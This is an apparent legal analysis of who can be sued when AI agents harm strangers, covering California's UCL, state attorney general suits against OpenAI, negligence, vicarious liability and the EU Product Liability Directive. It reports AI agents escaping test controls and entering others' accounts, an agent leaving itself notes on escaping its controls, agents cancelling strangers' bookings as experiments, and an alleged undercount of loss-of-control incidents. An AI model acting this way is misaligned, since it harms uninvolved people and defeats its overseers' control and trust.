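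The UCL is useful to people harmed by a breach of AI rules because it lets claimants treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice, even if that law gives individuals no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's Supreme Court let a private company sue shops under the UCL for selling cigarettes to children, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal law on such sales. LawAI, a research institute, expects the UCL to be used, probably by the attorney general, to enforce a Californian law on AI training data that has no enforcement clause of its own. SB 53 is less clear-cut because it lets only the attorney general claim its penalties. A court could read this as excluding private UCL claims based on SB 53, or as reserving only the penalties for the attorney general.

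However, private claimants cannot get damages under the UCL. They can ask for an order against the practice and the return of money the company took from them. Even if the four nonprofits won everything they asked for, the people whose accounts the agents entered would receive nothing.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case for the general public, even without an injury. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses, such as garages and restaurants, over trivial breaches and collecting settlements. That November, the state's voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have suffered an "injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The customer in the waitlist case would fail this test, since a free place on a waiting list is neither money nor property. A cloud-computing customer would pass if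 an agent had run up charges on their account.

An association cannot rely on its members' losses under the UCL, so the nonprofits need losses of their own. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is a helpful precedent. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents tens of thousands of doctors, thought the policy harmed patients. Its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and trying to persuade Aetna to change it. Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing, because it would have paid its staff the same salaries anyway.

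California's Supreme Court unanimously sided with the association because the staff time it spent had value and could not be used for its other work. An organisation can meet the test if an unfair practice threatens its mission and it diverts resources to respond. But the mission must be genuine and predate the dispute. The cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count, because otherwise anyone could create standing by hiring a lawyer.

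The nonprofits appear to be following this precedent, since EconoTimes reports an allegation that Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to address AI risks. If the allegation holds up, one plaintiff with standing should be enough for the case to continue.

The companies will very likely attack that allegation. Proposition 64 expressly took the phrase "injury in fact" from the federal rules on standing, and the U.S. Supreme Court tightened those rules in the mifepristone case a year after *Aetna*. The companies could argue that California's test tightened too, so a group can no longer rely on its spending to show injury. The nonprofits would answer that the California Supreme Court decides what state law means and has not overruled *Aetna*. That answer should succeed in a California trial court, which must follow *Aetna* unless the state Supreme Court overrules it.

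Causation is a bigger problem for the nonprofits. The medical association responded to one insurer's policy, while Irreplaceable seems to have responded to AI risks in general. The companies can argue that Irreplaceable would have spent the same money even if any one of them had behaved perfectly, and that worry about future superintelligence is not a loss caused by a past practice. Its best evidence would be specific work, such as the hours its staff spent helping people after the Hugging Face breach.

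Standing would only let the nonprofits argue their case. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported in September that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of safety problems substantial but the requested orders much harder to justify. He objects that the complaint equates not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. A judge may also feel that the legislature should decide whether to freeze an entire industry. A narrower request, such as that the companies test agents only on computers without an internet connection, would fit the known incidents better.

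### Attorneys general

Four days after the nonprofits filed, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court under the same law. The UCL allows the attorney general to sue without showing an injury or lost money, and California's nuisance law allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names "the People of the State of California" as the plaintiff.

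Bonta's case is narrower than the nonprofits' and has a more ordinary legal basis. He accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and of misleading the public about its precautions. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

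The attorney general can ask for more than the nonprofits can. He wants orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up related profits and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Penalties for the misleading statements could be far higher, because California's Supreme Court has counted violations by the number of people a seller deceived. But penalties go to public funds, and repayment would mainly help OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face and the other account holders paid OpenAI nothing in connection with the intrusion, so it would have no money to return to them as victims.

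Other states had acted earlier. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. After this request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards, Claims Journal reports. The judge had not yet ruled on the request, so a plaintiff with undoubted standing may have influenced the company without a court order. In October, eight more states sued over harm to ChatGPT users. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

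An attorney general who sues in federal court must show that the state has standing. Federal courts accept an injury to the state itself, such as lost tax revenue, and in some cases harm to the health or prosperity of a large part of its population. One resident's lost place in a gym class would not be enough. This is one reason these cases suit state courts, and one reason private lawyers cannot simply bring the same cases. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, suggests in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". But since 2004, the UCL has required such firms to have a client who lost money or property.

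State officials can also demand evidence before they sue. By 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Their demand covered the notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Three weeks later, Alabama announced a formal investigation (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

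Even an attorney general may not get everything he asks for. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. But a company that deletes records after receiving a subpoena risks serious penalties in court, so the subpoena may preserve evidence for people who do not yet know that an agent entered their accounts. They would still have to bring their own case and persuade a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the records.

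## Suing the user, the deployer or the developer for fault

The people whose accounts OpenAI's agents entered do not need an AI statute to sue. If someone leaves a ladder unsecured and it falls on a passer-by, the passer-by can sue without a law about ladders. Tort law applies to AI agents in the same way. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern the most advanced AI in the United States until regulation there becomes stricter. Stanciuc reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe.

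Europeans depend on general private law too. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault caused the harm. It has since withdrawn the proposal, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

A stranger has no contract with the user or the developer, so their main claim is negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being careless, and so caused damage that the law compensates.

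Courts have decided very few such cases about AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on how English law would apply to such cases. The statement does not bind courts and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Its main conclusion is that English law can deal with such harm without a special regime for AI.

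### Duty to a stranger

Suppose a man asks his agent to get him an earlier delivery from an online pharmacy. The agent frees a slot by cancelling a stranger's insulin delivery, and she ends up in hospital.

She has a good chance of showing that the man owed her a duty of care. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill from a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought her. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed her a duty even though she had bought nothing from it. British courts have since generally required people to take care not to injure anyone they can foresee injuring, and American courts take a similar view. A care home that ran the agent to speed up its residents' orders would be a deployer and would owe the stranger the same kind of duty. A court would probably expect the care home to know more about its software than the man knows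 about his.

The developer's duty is less certain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the Taskforce's statement, distinguishes companies that build an application for one purpose from those that build general-purpose models. The maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful mistakes doctors would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over uses it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. People can use such a model for almost anything, so it is hard to show that the developer should have foreseen pharmacy deliveries.

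The Taskforce also suggests that a company may be more likely to owe a duty if it has previously released updates to address risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising because it seems to reward companies that do nothing. But a company that leaves a known fault unrepaired also takes a risk, because a court may still find that it owed a duty and breached it.

### Carelessness and foresight

American courts sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

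*B* < *P* × *L*

The same mistake can be reasonable for a user to risk but unreasonable for a developer. Suppose that one in 10,000 bookings by an agent wrongly removes a stranger from a class worth $20. The expected harm is a fifth of a cent per booking, so a user who doesn't watch the agent is hardly careless. But a developer whose agents make 50 million bookings a year should expect 5,000 removals and $100,000 of harm. If the developer could prevent them for less than $100,000 a year by making the agent ask before cancelling anything that belongs to someone else, it would be careless under the formula not to do so.

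Developers may argue that they could not foresee what the agent would do. Foreseeability is central to tort law, and Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. But a defendant can be liable without foreseeing the exact course of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was badly burned in an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play.

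In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to agents, arguing that published incidents have put deployers on notice that agents may exceed their instructions and do things they cannot undo. Blycha and colleagues have a reason to emphasise the legal danger of running unregistered agents, because they propose a system for registering them. But their argument is sound for companies that follow AI news, and since August 2026 it has been hard for a developer to claim that nobody could foresee an agent cancelling a stranger's booking. The argument is weaker against someone who has only just installed an assistant.

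Knowing about a risk doesn't settle what a reasonable developer would do about it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that norms for AI safety are still emerging, which makes carelessness harder to prove. But he expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

A claimant may be able to show fault without knowing what went on inside the model. Anat Lior gave Axios the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. English and American courts have long drawn this inference in cases such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. It requires an accident that rarely happens unless somebody was careless, and usually a defendant who controlled whatever caused it. Both are harder to show when an agent cancels the wrong delivery than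 when a car runs a red light. Courts know little about how often a well-built agent makes such a mistake, and the user, the deployer and the developer can each say that another of them was in control.

### Proving the cause

The woman who missed her insulin must normally show that she would have received it if the defendant had been careful. This is fairly easy against the man if he told his agent to do "whatever it takes". It is harder against the developer, because she must show that better testing would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it.

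She may lack the records to show either. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and a crew member's family could not prove how loud it had been. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach has made proof difficult. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the Taskforce expects courts to do the same if a company should have recorded what its AI did and failed to. This rule would help her more against a care home or a developer than against a private user, who probably has no duty to keep logs. Experts could also run the agent again with different instructions or safeguards, if the developer still has the same version.

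The agent's own decision may also break the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, as an independent choice by another adult often does. Mandagere explains that the Taskforce instead compares an autonomous AI to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves matches with a small child is usually still responsible for the fire, even if the child lit it on purpose. The Taskforce therefore considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

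That sounds much worse for model developers than the Taskforce's doubts about whether they owe a duty. The two statements are compatible, because both depend on what the developer could foresee, but they leave a court considerable discretion. During the Taskforce's consultation, APIL, an association of lawyers for injured people, warned of a "justice gap" if new behaviour learned by an AI broke the chain of causation. The comparison with a child largely meets this concern when the behaviour is foreseeable, but when it isn't, the injured person may still have nobody to sue.

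### Lost money without an injury

If the woman proves all this, she can claim for her illness and for the wages she lost while in hospital. If the agent had instead deleted a freelancer's only meeting with a client, the freelancer might have lost more money but been unable to claim any of it.

The reason is the rule on pure economic loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the cable supplying electricity to a steel factory. The outage damaged the metal in the furnace and prevented the factory from processing four more batches. The English Court of Appeal allowed compensation for the damaged metal and the lost profit on it, but not for the lost profit on the other four batches. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), rejecting claims by businesses that lost customers when a large gas leak drove residents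 away.

Courts that bar claims for purely financial loss fear that one careless act could otherwise lead to endless claims. A cut cable, for example, may affect a factory, its customers and their customers. The fear is even more reasonable for agents that act for millions of people. But the rule also excludes cases with one victim and an obvious loss. French law, unlike German law, has no general exclusion of this kind.

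The main exceptions require a closer relationship. For example, a bank that gives a customer careless advice may have to pay for the resulting loss, because it took responsibility for the advice and the customer relied on it. A stranger harmed by an agent usually hasn't relied on anyone in this way.

English law also lets people sue over some deliberate financial harm, such as when someone persuades a supplier to break a contract. These claims, called economic torts, would fit many of the things agents do to strangers, but they generally require the defendant to have intended the interference. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists them, along with data protection and competition law, among the subjects the Taskforce's statement excludes.

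### Tool, representative or employee

A claimant cannot sue an AI agent, so they have to connect its acts to a person or company. The simplest way is to treat the agent as a tool. Someone who carelessly drops a hammer on a pedestrian is liable for their own carelessness, and courts have treated ordinary software in much the same way. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court had to decide whether anyone had known about the mistake, and the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the software. Solicitors Journal points out that this program followed fixed rules. Nobody wrote code telling the gym agent to cancel the first person's place, so a court could not examine a programmer's knowledge in the same way.

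In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as legal representatives of whoever deploys them. A company is bound by a contract that its human representative signs within their authority, and Schneier sees no reason why this should change when the representative is software. The main obstacle is that a legal agent has to be a person, though a company can be one. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, a federal court let a job applicant argue that a software vendor had acted as employers' agent. Even without that obstacle, the rules on representatives mostly protect people who deal with a representative, and the woman waiting for insulin never dealt with the man's agent.

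The stranger would gain more if courts treated the agent like an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The care home would therefore be liable if a human assistant carelessly cancelled the insulin while arranging its orders. If software does the same thing, the care home is liable only if it was careless itself, because software cannot commit a legal wrong for which somebody else could be responsible. The stranger may lose her claim just because the care home automated a job.

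The Taskforce confirms that vicarious liability does not extend to an AI's acts. An employer can still be vicariously liable when an employee misuses AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes another partial substitute, which is a duty that an organisation cannot hand over to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had chosen the tool with care. But such duties protect patients and employees, not strangers.

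A legislature could extend vicarious liability to AI agents. It would have to decide which company counts as the employer, what standard to apply to the agent's conduct, and whether to include private users. Making a large company pay for its agent's mistakes seems fair, but the same rule could financially ruin a person whose agent made a mistake while booking a gym class.

### An airline's chatbot and Google's summaries

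Courts have found it easier to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was, in words Schneier quotes, a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

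The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims online, rejected the argument. It held that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sensible.

A German case involved two Munich publishers that had no contract with Google. In January 2026 they discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked them to scams and subscription traps. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, none of the pages that Google displayed connected the publishers with the dubious firms, and the first source did not mention them at all. Google received a complaint on 2 February, but a similar summary was still appearing eight days later.

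German courts had previously treated search engines mainly as intermediaries, which have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. On 28 May, a Munich regional court held that Google's AI summaries were the company's own statements, because they used their own words and structure, contained claims found in none of the sources, and came from a system that Google alone controlled. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

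The court held Google directly responsible partly because treating it as an intermediary would leave some victims without adequate legal protection. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the false claims, and the court noted that the AI Act offered only a complaint to an authority. The lack of a remedy under the AI Act therefore helped the publishers get one under ordinary law, and this reasoning matters well beyond search engines.

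Other German courts are moving in the same direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) mentions decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case may go to the Bundesgerichtshof.

A stranger suing the user of an agent has a harder claim than the airline passenger or the publishers had. The customer on the gym's waiting list, for example, has none of their advantages. The passenger and the publishers could see what the AI had written and on whose website. Each company had chosen to offer its AI to the public, whereas a user at home only wants something booked. The passenger had also relied on a statement from a company he was paying, which is the main exception to the rule on pure economic loss. The publishers were defending their reputation, which German law protects, and did not have to prove carelessness to get an order against Google.

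### When nobody intended the break-in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the chief US law against hacking, lets some victims sue, but they have to prove intent just as prosecutors do. Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act.

The intent requirement is easy to meet if a user tells an agent to break into a booking system. A user who learns that the agent has found a way in and tells it to continue probably meets it too. A user who only asks for a gym class does not intend a break-in. OpenAI meant its models to attack computers, but only those in its own test. Victims who sue under this law must usually also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could probably do so, but a gym customer could not.

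*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) shows how the same problem affects other laws. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The agents' autonomy protects both the user, whose request was too general to show any wish to infringe copyright, and the developer, who can say that its product has many lawful uses.

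Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how the agent worked and treat this as evidence about the people behind it. The goals it pursued would help show intent, its ability to predict consequences would help show foresight, and its safeguards would help show whether someone took reasonable care. Using safeguards as evidence of care fits easily into negligence law. Inferring intent from the agent's goals is more doubtful, because an agent may pursue a goal in a way that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

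Gervais and Nay base another proposal on how courts already treat intent. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, courts infer people's intent from their conduct and attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. This shows that the law can be flexible, but a court that attributes intent to a company normally relies on what some employee knew or wanted. With a rogue agent, there may be no such employee, and a criminal court in particular should hesitate to assume there was one.

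### Whether existing law can cope

Gabriel Weil warns that some acts may leave nobody liable, a problem that combines those of intent and vicarious liability. Suppose a developer tests an agent as well as anyone could, and the agent still empties a stranger's bank account. A human thief would be liable, and so might the thief's employer. But the developer did not intend the theft and was not careless, and the user only asked for help with a budget. The stranger therefore has no claim based on fault against anyone who made or used the agent.

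Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants companies to answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. He had already argued for three changes in a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk:

- Courts should treat the training and use of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for harm even if they were careful.
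- Courts should be able to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a small incident could easily have been a catastrophe. Nobody may be left to collect compensation after the catastrophe itself, so the threat of a lawsuit has to come earlier.
- Developers should have to carry liability insurance.

The first change would let the robbed stranger sue the developer without proving fault. The third would make it more likely that the developer could pay. Neither would help the gym customer, because liability for abnormally dangerous activities generally covers injury and damaged property, not a lost place in a queue.

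In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs refinements rather than an overhaul, and that people exaggerate how different AI is from other products. Courts have developed ways to decide cases in which a patient dies after poor treatment and nobody can know whether good treatment would have saved them. Herbosch would use similar solutions when nobody can tell whether a better AI system would have prevented the harm. He accepts that AI systems cause some special difficulties when they are very complex and opaque, or when their benefits go largely to people other than their developers and users.

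Herbosch is persuasive about causation, but his comparison with medicine is weaker when the injured person is a stranger, because a doctor clearly owes the patient a duty. The comparison also doesn't resolve Weil's case, in which everyone was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne likewise asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

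How often careful developers will cause serious harm is uncertain. In the 2026 incidents, victims could have pointed to several possible failures. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a warning, and the gym agent tried out a cancellation on a real customer. Calo's view that negligence law can be useful therefore seems right for now. He also doubts that courts that consider AI socially useful would hold its developers liable without fault under current law, so Weil's first change would probably need legislation. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

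### Several agents at once

The Taskforce is least certain about agents that work together. According to A&O Shearman, it acknowledges that these agents can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways, and that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for very autonomous systems unless tort law develops further.

Under English law, if several parties each breach a duty and together cause one harm, a claimant may not have to prove that the harm would have been avoided without a particular party's breach. It can be enough to show that the party "materially contributed" to the damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this rule to AI.

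If three companies' agents together cancel a stranger's insulin order, the stranger could argue that all three companies contributed. One company might have let its agent hire other agents without checks, another might have ignored reports that its agent gave reckless instructions, and the third might have let its agent cancel orders without asking anyone. American courts can divide responsibility among careless parties, as the Justice Speakers Institute notes.

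But the rule applies only if each company was careless. If three well-designed agents cause harm only because they interact in an unusual way, no company has breached a duty, and the victim bears the loss unless product liability applies. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

### The waitlist and crowding-out cases

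In the *waitlist case*, the steps usually considered difficult with AI are fairly easy. If the real agent's account is true, the agent told its user that it had cancelled the stranger's place, so the cause is fairly clear. The user might have been careless, particularly if he asked to move up the list before the agent acted. The developer might also have been careless if it had reason to know that its model experimented on real bookings.

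The claim fails because the customer lost only a free place on a waiting list. English and American courts would very probably find that neither the user nor the developer owed a duty to protect that place. If the waiting list had been for an operation and the delay had made a patient's condition worse, the patient could have a substantial claim.

The customer might try to sue the user under the gym's rules. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), a yacht sank another before a race, and the House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with each other because both had entered under the same club rules. A gym's customers normally make a contract only with the gym, so a claim against the user is unlikely to work. The customer would do better to rely on their contract with the gym. If the gym promised to offer places in order, it may have broken its promise, whether or not it was careless. The customer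 would probably recover the price of a class.

In the *crowding-out case*, the learner can't show that anyone was careless. The rule on material contribution can help when no single user made the difference, but it applies only to people who broke a duty, and none of the sixty users did.

If the test centre had banned agents, the users would have broken its terms. The centre would then have a complaint against the users, but the terms would not normally create a duty to the learner. Even a learner who lost a job because they had no licence would be claiming pure economic loss.

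## Product liability without proof of fault

Even careful companies sometimes sell dangerous products. Suppose the handle of a new kettle snaps and scalds a dinner guest. In a negligence claim, she would have to show what the manufacturer did wrong in a factory she has never seen. Under *strict liability*, she only has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused her burn. She also doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer, so she can sue even though her host bought the kettle.

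In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car apparently lost its drive shaft, swerved into oncoming traffic and killed another driver. California's Supreme Court let the victims in the other car sue the manufacturer without proving fault. It reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car and choose a reputable make. A stranger harmed by somebody else's AI agent also had no chance to inspect or choose it.

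Strict product liability applies to manufacturers and some of their suppliers. A person who merely uses an agent, or a care home that runs one, is still liable only for carelessness.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's first product liability directive dates from 1985. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products released on that day under neither directive.

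An agent released in November 2026 falls under the old rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software. But a substantial change to a product, including one made by a software update, counts as a new release. A small repair would not qualify, but replacing the model behind an old agent might if it creates a danger that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment.

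The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software, and its preamble adds that it makes no difference whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book that recommends a poisonous mushroom is not strictly liable. A developer might argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information, but that argument is much weaker for an agent that takes an action, such as cancelling a delivery.

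### Who counts as the manufacturer

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a travel company that puts its brand on another firm's agent is therefore liable as a manufacturer. A company is also liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent without the original manufacturer's involvement and then releases it. The maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

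Many AI developers are American, so the Directive also lets victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If a victim can't find any responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This could matter in a case like the gym incident, where the user connected a commercial model to OpenClaw, a free program. If OpenClaw falls under this exception, nobody is liable as manufacturer of the combination, and the victim would have to show that the model was itself a defective product. If a company had sold the same combination, it would have been liable for defects in the free program too.

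### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large can expect, and they look at safety rather than usefulness, so an agent is not defective merely because it keeps booking the wrong hotel.

Developers cannot avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. They cannot blame the agent's unpredictability either, since the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Courts must also consider how other products will foreseeably affect the product in question, which could help claimants when one company's agent acts on another's instructions.

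The preamble also lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The idea comes from physical goods such as pacemakers, but it suits software because all copies of a model version are identical. One successful claim might therefore make it easier for later claimants to prove a defect.

It is less clear how many mistakes an agent may make before it counts as defective. The Directive does not say whether to compare an agent with a human assistant or with other agents, and the later release of a safer model does not by itself prove a defect. The comparison probably matters most for ordinary errors, such as confusing two customers with the same name. It probably matters less when an agent cancels a stranger's medicine as an experiment, because the public can reasonably expect that never to happen.

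### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The woman who ended up in hospital after somebody's agent cancelled her insulin delivery could sue the developer. If she then produces enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. According to the preamble, this includes documents that the developer first has to compile. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand. Trade secrecy does not automatically excuse the developer from disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees the secrets.

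Disclosure does not help an injured person find out whom to sue. It also covers only the evidence the developer has, and the most useful evidence may be the user's conversation with the agent. If the user is not a party to the case, whether the injured person can get that conversation depends on national law.

A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
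- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

The second presumption lets people rely on public safety rules in their own claims. If the AI Act required an agent to keep logs and it could not, the missing logs would count towards proving a defect. As with Germany's protective-purpose test, the rule must address the kind of danger that harmed the claimant, but the claimant does not need to show that legislators wanted individuals to sue over it. The presumption will be more useful once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027.

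Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. In very complicated cases, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

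The developer can rebut all of these presumptions, but they still put the claimant in a better position than ordinary negligence law does, where missing evidence usually counts against her.

### What a developer can say in its defence

A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the general state of knowledge, so a developer's own failure to look is no defence. The relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A developer that could update its agent in September 2026 could hardly argue that nobody knew agents might cancel strangers' bookings. The defence might still succeed for an entirely new kind of behaviour. The Directive lets countries exclude this defence under certain conditions.

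A manufacturer can normally also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

The user's recklessness does not reduce what the developer owes the stranger, though the developer may try to recover some of the money from the user. A contract cannot limit the stranger's claim either. The stranger has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. This helps people who learn late that an agent was involved, but most claims expire after ten years regardless of when the person found out.

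### Agents that escape from a test

A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. *Putting into service* means first using a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, before anyone has placed it on the market. The definition of a manufacturer includes companies that develop products for their own use. A laboratory in Paris that lets an unreleased agent do its purchasing has therefore probably put the agent into service.

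A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach is a harder case. The developer would argue that it was only experimenting, on its own computers and outside the EU. A victim with a server in Frankfurt could answer that the agent ran code there, and that a company that tests models in order to sell them is acting commercially.

The Court of Justice interpreted the old version of this exemption narrowly. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made in another hospital's pharmacy. The fluid had never been on sale, but the Court held that using it in treatment was enough to put it into circulation. The Court saw the exemption as meant mainly for cases such as theft, where somebody else takes a product out of the manufacturing process. The preamble to the new Directive mentions a similar case. An agent escaping by itself differs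 from these cases because nobody else has taken it.

Still, the Danish hospital intended to use the fluid on a patient, while OpenAI meant to keep its models away from other people's computers, so the developer's argument seems stronger under the current wording. Courts have not yet decided the question, and Hugging Face could not raise it anyway, because only natural persons can claim compensation for their damage.

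### Which damage counts

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses that data privately.

| What a defective agent does to a stranger | Compensation under the Directive? |
|---|---|
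| It cancels an insulin delivery and the patient falls ill | Yes, including lost wages |
| It sends threats that lead to a diagnosed depression | Yes |
| It turns off a building's heating and a neighbour's pipes burst | Yes, for damage to the neighbour's private property |
| It deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| It deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data is professional |
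| It pays the stranger's savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It rejects a job applicant because of her ethnic origin | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| It reads private medical records | No, because a breach of privacy alone does not count |
| It takes someone's place in a queue | No |

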